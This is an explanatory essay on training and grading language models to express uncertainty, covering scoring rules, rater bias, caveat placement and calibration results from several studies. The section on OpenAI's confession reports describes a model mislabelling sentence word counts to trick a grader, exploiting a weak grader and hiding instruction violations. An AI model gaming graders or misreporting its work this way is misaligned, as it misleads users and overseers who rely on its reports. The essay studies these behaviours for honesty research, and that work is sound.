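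Models do not always follow the Model Spec. In OpenAI's compliance tests, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall. In earlier generations, reasoning models complied noticeably better than models that replied without reasoning. Some of the improvement over time is expected, because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training the older models. The scores cover the whole document, so they do not measure how often a model expresses doubt when it should, or where in its answer it does so.

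### Points for guessing

Companies may ask models to be honest about doubt and still train and select them in ways that discourage it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of language models reward guessing because they count answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the expected scores are:

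- Guess: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3
- "I don't know": 0

Over 100 such questions, guessing earns about 30 points and honesty earns none. The result changes if a wrong answer loses points. With a penalty of w and a probability p of being right, a guess is worth

p − (1 − p)w,

which is above zero only if p is greater than w / (1 + w). When w is 1, a model should guess only if it is more than 50% sure. When w is 3, it needs to be more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a threshold in their instructions, so that a model knows how much confidence an answer requires.

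This argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but not directly why they hedge too little. A grader that checks only for the right number would give "8", "probably 8" and "8, though I may have miscounted" the same mark. It might reject "8 or 9, depending on whether 400 counts", because that reply does not commit to one answer. Right-or-wrong grading could therefore encourage a model to commit first and mention the exception later, but this is an inference that none of the studies described here tested.

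OpenAI uses a finer ranking in its 2025 Model Spec, though it doesn't assign numbers to the outcomes. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

| Reply | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 1 | −1 | 2p − 1 |
| Hedged answer | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4p − 0.6 |
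| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these scores, a model does best by answering confidently when it is more than about 67% sure, hedging when it is between 43% and 67% sure, and declining when it is less than 43% sure. At 60%, for example, a hedged answer earns 0.24 points on average, a confident one 0.20, and no answer 0.

The ranking alone doesn't guarantee that hedging is ever the best choice. If a hedged right answer scored 0.5 and a hedged wrong one scored −0.9, the outcomes would keep the same order, but a model would always do better by answering confidently when it was more than 50% sure and declining when it was less sure. How often training encourages hedging therefore depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order.

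None of these calculations depends on where the hedge appears. "I think it is 8" and "It is 8, I think" both count as hedged answers. If training scored replies this way, it would affect how often a model hedged but would not favor putting the hedge last.

### What raters prefer

Many companies also train models on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Any bias raters have against wording that expresses doubt can pass into the language model this way, even if the doubt is justified.

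In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that human raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty in the preference data that developers used for this kind of training. The data predate the current generation of models, and companies may since have changed their instructions to raters or their reward models. The finding is consistent with the many unhedged errors in *Wrong with Confidence*, but it concerns whether a reply expresses doubt, not where in the reply the doubt appears.

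Raters may prefer replies that put the answer before the caveat. Those who compare many long replies may pay most attention to the opening, and a reply that begins with reservations may seem evasive next to one that begins with an answer. A caveat at the end would then satisfy a rule about honesty without lowering ratings much. To test this, researchers could show raters pairs of replies with the same answer and caveat in opposite orders, then score the same pairs with a reward model. If raters consistently preferred the late caveat and the reward model consistently scored it higher, preference training would be a plausible cause of the order.

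### The convention of giving the conclusion first

Models can also learn to answer first from ordinary human writing. The Minto pyramid principle is one convention that encourages this. News reports also traditionally open with the most important facts and leave the details for later, and military and business writers have the rule of "bottom line up front". Readers who stop early still get the main message, but the qualifications are among the first things they miss.

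Other kinds of writing put the warning first. Instructions for dangerous equipment usually warn readers before the step that could hurt them, since a warning afterwards would be useless. A model's training text contains both orders, and later training can make one the default.

Anthropic's instructions favour putting the conclusion first. In September 2026, Anthropic told Claude to work out the most important thing to say and help readers find it quickly. After using tools such as web search, Claude should state the answer in one or two sentences. These rules allow an early caveat, which is sometimes the most important thing to say. Claude may also decline a request for a one-word answer on a contested issue and give a fuller answer instead, so Anthropic does not always want a short conclusion first.

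### Whether the instructions cause the order

System prompts change how models behave. Anthropic reports that safety instructions in the system prompt improved Claude Mythos 5.1's behaviour when it tested the model on its website. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model, so it is reasonable to expect instructions about caveats to have some effect on it too. But Anthropic's result concerned safety and does not show how large that effect is.

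The published prompts cannot explain late caveats in general. Anthropic does not apply them when developers use Claude through its API, the interface for building it into other software. Most of the experiments described so far also used open models, with prompts the researchers wrote themselves. If those models also put caveats last, something other than the published prompts must be the cause.

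Even the prompt text published on Anthropic's website is incomplete. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a feature missing from its prompt, the model replied that further instructions follow the core prompt, including guidelines for web search and citations. This is the model's own account of its input, but it describes rules that the published prompt does not contain. Some of the unpublished instructions could affect where caveats go.

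A first test would be to give a model the same questions three times, once with instructions to put caveats at the end, once with instructions to put them at the start, and once with no instructions about them. If late caveats were common only in the first case, the instruction would be the cause. If they were just as common with no instruction, the model must have acquired the tendency earlier.

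To find out when a model began putting caveats last, researchers would need to compare versions from different stages of training, starting with the base model, which has not yet had instruction tuning or preference training. They could ask each version the same questions, without a company's system prompt, and record where the caveats fall.

| Where late caveats first become common | Likely source |
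|---|---|
| In the base model | Human writing, or the effects of writing from left to right |
| After instruction tuning | The order used in the sample replies |
| After preference training | The preferences of raters or the reward model |
| Only with the company's system prompt | The instruction |

Developers of open models often release both base and tuned versions, so outsiders can run parts of this comparison. Ferrando and colleagues made a similar comparison when they traced Gemma 2's recognition of unfamiliar names to a stage before chat training. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to run the test on their own leading models, because outsiders don't have access to the earlier versions.

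The base model's output would be the hardest to interpret. The model continues whatever kind of document the prompt resembles, so a question laid out like a quiz would produce different caveats from one laid out like a letter to a doctor, and researchers would need to test several layouts. The training data for recent base models also includes many chatbot replies from the internet, so these models may have learned to put the caveat last from earlier models that companies had trained or instructed to do so.

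## Training a model to signal doubt during or after its reasoning

Researchers can also reward a model directly for signalling doubt, and choose where in the reply the signal goes. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They trained one version to state a confidence score after its answer, and another to insert the marker `<uncertain>` in its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact.

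Both versions answered factual questions, many of which required combining several facts. The researchers used reinforcement learning and scored the replies with a fixed rule. Unlike probing, this training changes what the model writes.

### A reward for stating the true probability

Let p be the confidence that the model states, from 0 to 1. The reward is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

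q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)².

The last form is largest when p equals q, so the model does best by stating the true probability. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | −0.27 |

A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't penalize a confident guess, but under this rule such a guess loses points on average. The best available reward, q², also rises with q, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

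In the main text, Guo and colleagues describe a simpler reward of p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. Its expected value would be (2q − 1)p, so the model would do best by stating 1 whenever q was above one half and 0 whenever it was below. Their appendix uses the squared version and calls it the final design. Many of the trained model's scores fell between these two extremes, which fits the squared version better.

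*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes this general approach as the recent way to train calibration. The model states a number after its answer, and a proper scoring rule grades that number. One weakness, according to the paper, is that the model learns about its score only through a single reward for the reply.

### How much the end score improved

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Training reduced this error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

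The calibration error reported for the untrained model must be too low. Its average stated confidence was 86.9%, about 52 percentage points above its accuracy, and calibration error cannot be smaller than that gap. The improvement was therefore probably larger than Guo and colleagues report.

Before training, the model gave 88.6% of its wrong answers a confidence above 0.7. After training, it gave only 3.9% of its wrong answers a confidence that high, and about 65% a confidence of 0.3 or less. Besides lowering the scores on wrong answers, training made high confidence a better sign that the model was right. In a test with repeated attempts at 500 questions, the untrained model was right only 23.6% of the time on questions where it stated a confidence of at least 0.7. The trained model was right 78.1% of the time on such questions, although it stated that much confidence on only 62 of the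 500.

The overall calibration error of 0.049 masks underconfidence on one question set and overconfidence on another. On TriviaQA, the trained model was right 68.4% of the time, but its average confidence was about 48%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts, it was right 28.0% of the time with an average confidence of about 44%. When the researchers measured each of the five sets separately, calibration error averaged about 0.12. Someone who mostly asked one kind of question would therefore get less reliable confidence scores than the overall figure suggests.

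Simpler methods did not work as well. Rescaling the untrained model's scores lowered calibration error on one set, but more than half of the wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5. Training the model to imitate better scores reduced that share to 7–9% but slightly lowered accuracy. Training with the reward reduced the share from 88.5% to 3.2% and raised accuracy by about 3 points.

### A marker inside the reasoning

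For the marker, the reward depends on whether the final answer is right and whether the marker appears anywhere in the reply.

| Final answer | With the marker | Without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Wrong | 0 | −2.0 |

If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected rewards are:

- With the marker: 3.5q
- Without it: 5q − 2(1 − q) = 7q − 2

Using the marker gives a higher average reward when 3.5q is greater than 7q − 2, or when q is below 4/7 (about 57%). At q = 0.3, for example, the average reward is 1.05 with the marker and 0.1 without it. At q = 0.8, the figures are 2.8 and 3.6. The marker therefore indicates only that q is below the threshold, and does not distinguish a 10% chance of being right from a 50% chance. To discourage overuse, the researchers also deducted points from replies with more than two markers.

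This reward does not depend on where the model puts the marker. The position probably comes from the instruction to emit the marker at the point of doubt and from the sample replies the model was trained on before reinforcement learning.

In the published examples, the marker first appears partway through the reasoning, before the final answer. One question was where the founder of the National Women's Party was born. The model identified her as Alice Paul, wrote that it could not find her birthplace, and inserted the marker at that point.

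In two other examples, the model wrote the marker after stating its answer in the reasoning. It wrote that a film's composer was Indian, added the marker, and then gave "Indian" as its final answer, which was wrong. It also wrote that England had won the World Cup in 1966, added the marker, and then correctly answered 1966. So a signal designed to come early can still follow the claim it concerns. The "check afterwards" explanation predicts this, but a few selected examples aren't enough to tell how common it is.

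### How many errors the marker catches

The share of replies that were both wrong and marked rose from 37.97% to 58.70%, averaged over six sets of questions. Guo and colleagues label these figures as shares of the wrong answers, but they must be shares of all replies, because adding the share of replies that were right and marked gives the total share of marked replies. Among wrong answers alone, the share that were marked rose from about 46% to about 82%.

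Training also raised the share of right answers that were marked, from about 3% to about 36%. Marked answers were still wrong about 85% of the time, so the marker was a strong warning on these difficult questions. Unmarked answers were right about 59% of the time, up from 28% before training, but that is still too low for a reader to rely on.

The paper also reports that 88.3% of wrong answers triggered retrieval, a search for documents that might help. The system that decides when to search also uses a probe that reads the model's activations, so this figure is not the share of wrong answers in which a reader would see the marker. In another test with 1,100 questions, the marker appeared in 72.9% of wrong answers.

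Some unmarked errors are very simple replies. When asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, the model answered golf in a single step, but the right answer is water polo. Training cannot make a model mark a doubt it never registers, and such a short reply leaves little reasoning in which a doubt could arise.

Accuracy rose from 17.67% to 28.53% with the marker training, but better formatting could account for the whole gain. The researchers graded the answer line, and the share of replies with a proper one rose from 58.90% to 99.93%. If all the untrained model's right answers came in replies with such a line, it was right in about 30% of those replies, slightly better than the trained model. The formatting difference also makes the change in marker coverage harder to interpret, because some of the untrained model's "wrong answers" may have been replies with no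 gradable answer.

Guo and colleagues then used each signal to control retrieval on 2,500 questions. The version with the end score answered 41.6% correctly and searched on 48.1% of questions, compared with 40.9% and 61.4% for the version with the marker. A system that always searched answered 28.4% correctly, but some of the difference could come from other effects of the training, such as formatting.

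The test didn't measure the marker's main advantage, which is that a system could stop at the marker and search before an error spreads through the rest of the reasoning. In every condition, the model first wrote a complete answer, then searched if the signal called for it, and then answered again.

### What changes inside the network

The two kinds of training changed the model's weights by similar amounts and in similar places, but affected its activations differently. Guo and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models layer by layer at the point where each signal appears. Their measure equals 1 when the activations for different examples are arranged the same way in both models.

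For the end score, the measure stayed close to 1 in every layer. The untrained model's last layer already contained a weak pattern running from low to high confidence, and training made it clearer. The model seems to have learned to report a signal it already had. This fits the representation of confidence that Kumaran and colleagues found right after the answer in Gemma 3 27B. It also suggests that the model's poor scores before this training were partly a habit from earlier training, since the model had better information than it expressed.

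For the marker, the two models grew less alike in the later layers. The model's predictions also changed for the words around the marker, while for the end score they changed mainly at the score's digits. Interrupting the reasoning to signal doubt therefore appears to require more new computation than reporting it at the end.

Another test suggests that neither signal depends on a single position. Replacing the activations at the digits of the end score hardly changed the output, but replacing them at random points in the reasoning had a larger effect. Doubt may build during the reasoning and become visible only where the model has learned to express it. Guo and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because each test altered the activations at only one position.

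### Doubt beside each claim in a long answer

A single confidence score for a biography with ten solid facts and two guesses can't show which facts are the guesses. *LoVeC* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve confidence scores in long factual texts. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated by default and that fine-tuning improved them.

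In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to break its draft into separate claims and give each one a confidence score. Software then drops the claims that score below a chosen threshold, and the model writes the final answer from the rest, with the score printed beside each claim. The reader sees which of the remaining claims are less certain, but not which ones the software removed.

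Liu and Wang first tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together, but the model learned to assign high confidence to nearly all its claims. They then trained the two separately. To teach calibration, they showed the model pairs of drafts that made the same claims with different confidence scores, and trained it to prefer the draft whose scores better matched the facts.

The accuracy reward gives each claim 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus a fixed penalty of 0.6. A claim with probability q of being right therefore earns q − 0.6 on average, so the model gains by leaving out claims it is less than 60% sure of, whereas a different reward might encourage it to add a caveat.

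The share of correct claims in biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the calibration error of the confidence scores for those claims also rose, from the original model's 0.124 to 0.189. On a broader set of questions, calibration error fell from 0.162 to 0.136.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to attach a score to each sentence. Another model then rewrote the answer, replacing the scores with suitable hedges, which are easier to read than a row of numbers. Each trained model also predicted how well its scores matched its real confidence. Among replies with better-than-average scores, training gave more weight to those where this prediction was accurate.

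Training raised Qwen3-8B's score for how well its hedges matched its confidence from 0.54 to 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to improve their hedging. Human raters also preferred the new hedges to those from an earlier training method in at least 95% of comparisons on each of four qualities, including naturalness and helpfulness.

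The method used the consistency of the model's own answers as its training target, so it would teach a model to state a mistake without hedging if the model made that mistake every time.

Both systems write the answer in more than one stage, so they can put a score after a claim in the first stage and use that score to add "probably" before the claim in the second.

*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trains models to make less specific claims when their confidence is low, because a hedge such as "probably" leaves a claim as specific as before. A model with low confidence in someone's exact birth year might write that the person was born in the 1880s. The claim itself reflects the uncertainty, so there is no separate caveat to place before or after it.

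### An honest report after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a longer signal that always comes after the answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report when a system message requested one. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

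A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by making an admission. In Guo and colleagues' training, by contrast, one reward covers both the answer and the confidence score, so the formula has to give the model the most reward when it reports its confidence honestly.

In one example, a user asked for a letter in the voice of a famous chef, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its hidden reasoning that its word counts might not be exact, but in the letter it labelled the 11-word opening sentence "(12)". It admitted in its report that it had not met the requirement.

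The model's doubt arose before it wrote the letter, so generating text left to right did not force the late admission. OpenAI describes the labels as an attempt to trick the grader. If that is right, the model left the caveat out because of the incentives for the main answer, and included it once only honesty was rewarded.

OpenAI tested the reports on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of all cases. Because that total includes cases in which the model followed its instructions, the share of violations it failed to admit was higher. Most of these failures came from confusion, as when the model did not realize it had made a mistake. Such reports are therefore better at revealing known shortcuts than unnoticed errors.

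In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak grader for both the answers and the reports. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, but its reports became more accurate because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the reward. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and says it reveals bad behaviour without preventing it.

Training a model to report on itself could also change how it answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by storing the reporting behaviour in extra weights that stay off while the model writes its answer. The paper also describes earlier work in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions became more likely to admit to hidden goals.

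### What each position offers a reader

The position of a signal limits both what it can be based on and who will see it.

| Position | What it can do for a reader | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the reasoning | Warn that the model often fails on questions like this | Detect a slip in this particular answer |
| Marker during the reasoning | Show which step was doubtful | Show how doubtful it was, or help anyone if the reasoning stays hidden |
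| Hedge or score beside a claim | Show which claim to check | Reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently |
| Score after the answer | Rate the answer that the model actually gave | Warn someone who has stopped reading |
| Separate report | Describe broken instructions and difficult choices | Help a user who never sees the report |

Finlay and colleagues compared trained scores at the start and end of replies to mathematics problems. In their 30-billion-parameter model, a score given only before the reasoning had a low calibration error of 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, so it was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Scores given only at the end had AUROCs of 0.787 to 0.811. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.681 for the early score and 0.753 to 0.793 for the late scores.

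Some of the early score's weakness may come from the training method. Every attempt at a question has the same early target, the proportion of attempts that succeed. If the model gives similar early scores each time, the rewards barely differ and it learns little from them. When Finlay and colleagues trained both scores together from the start, the early scores collapsed to a handful of values. They solved this by training the early score first, for 400 of the smaller model's 500 steps.

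The smaller model used its reasoning to revise its confidence, but only slightly. On question sets unlike its training data, its confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found that waiting until after the answer to state confidence helped most in mathematics. There, without any special training, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average AUROC of 0.61 when they stated their confidence before answering and 0.77 when they stated it afterwards. The paper then trained a predictor that used an open model's activations before the answer to estimate the result a probe would give after it. This recovered much of the improvement in calibration from waiting.
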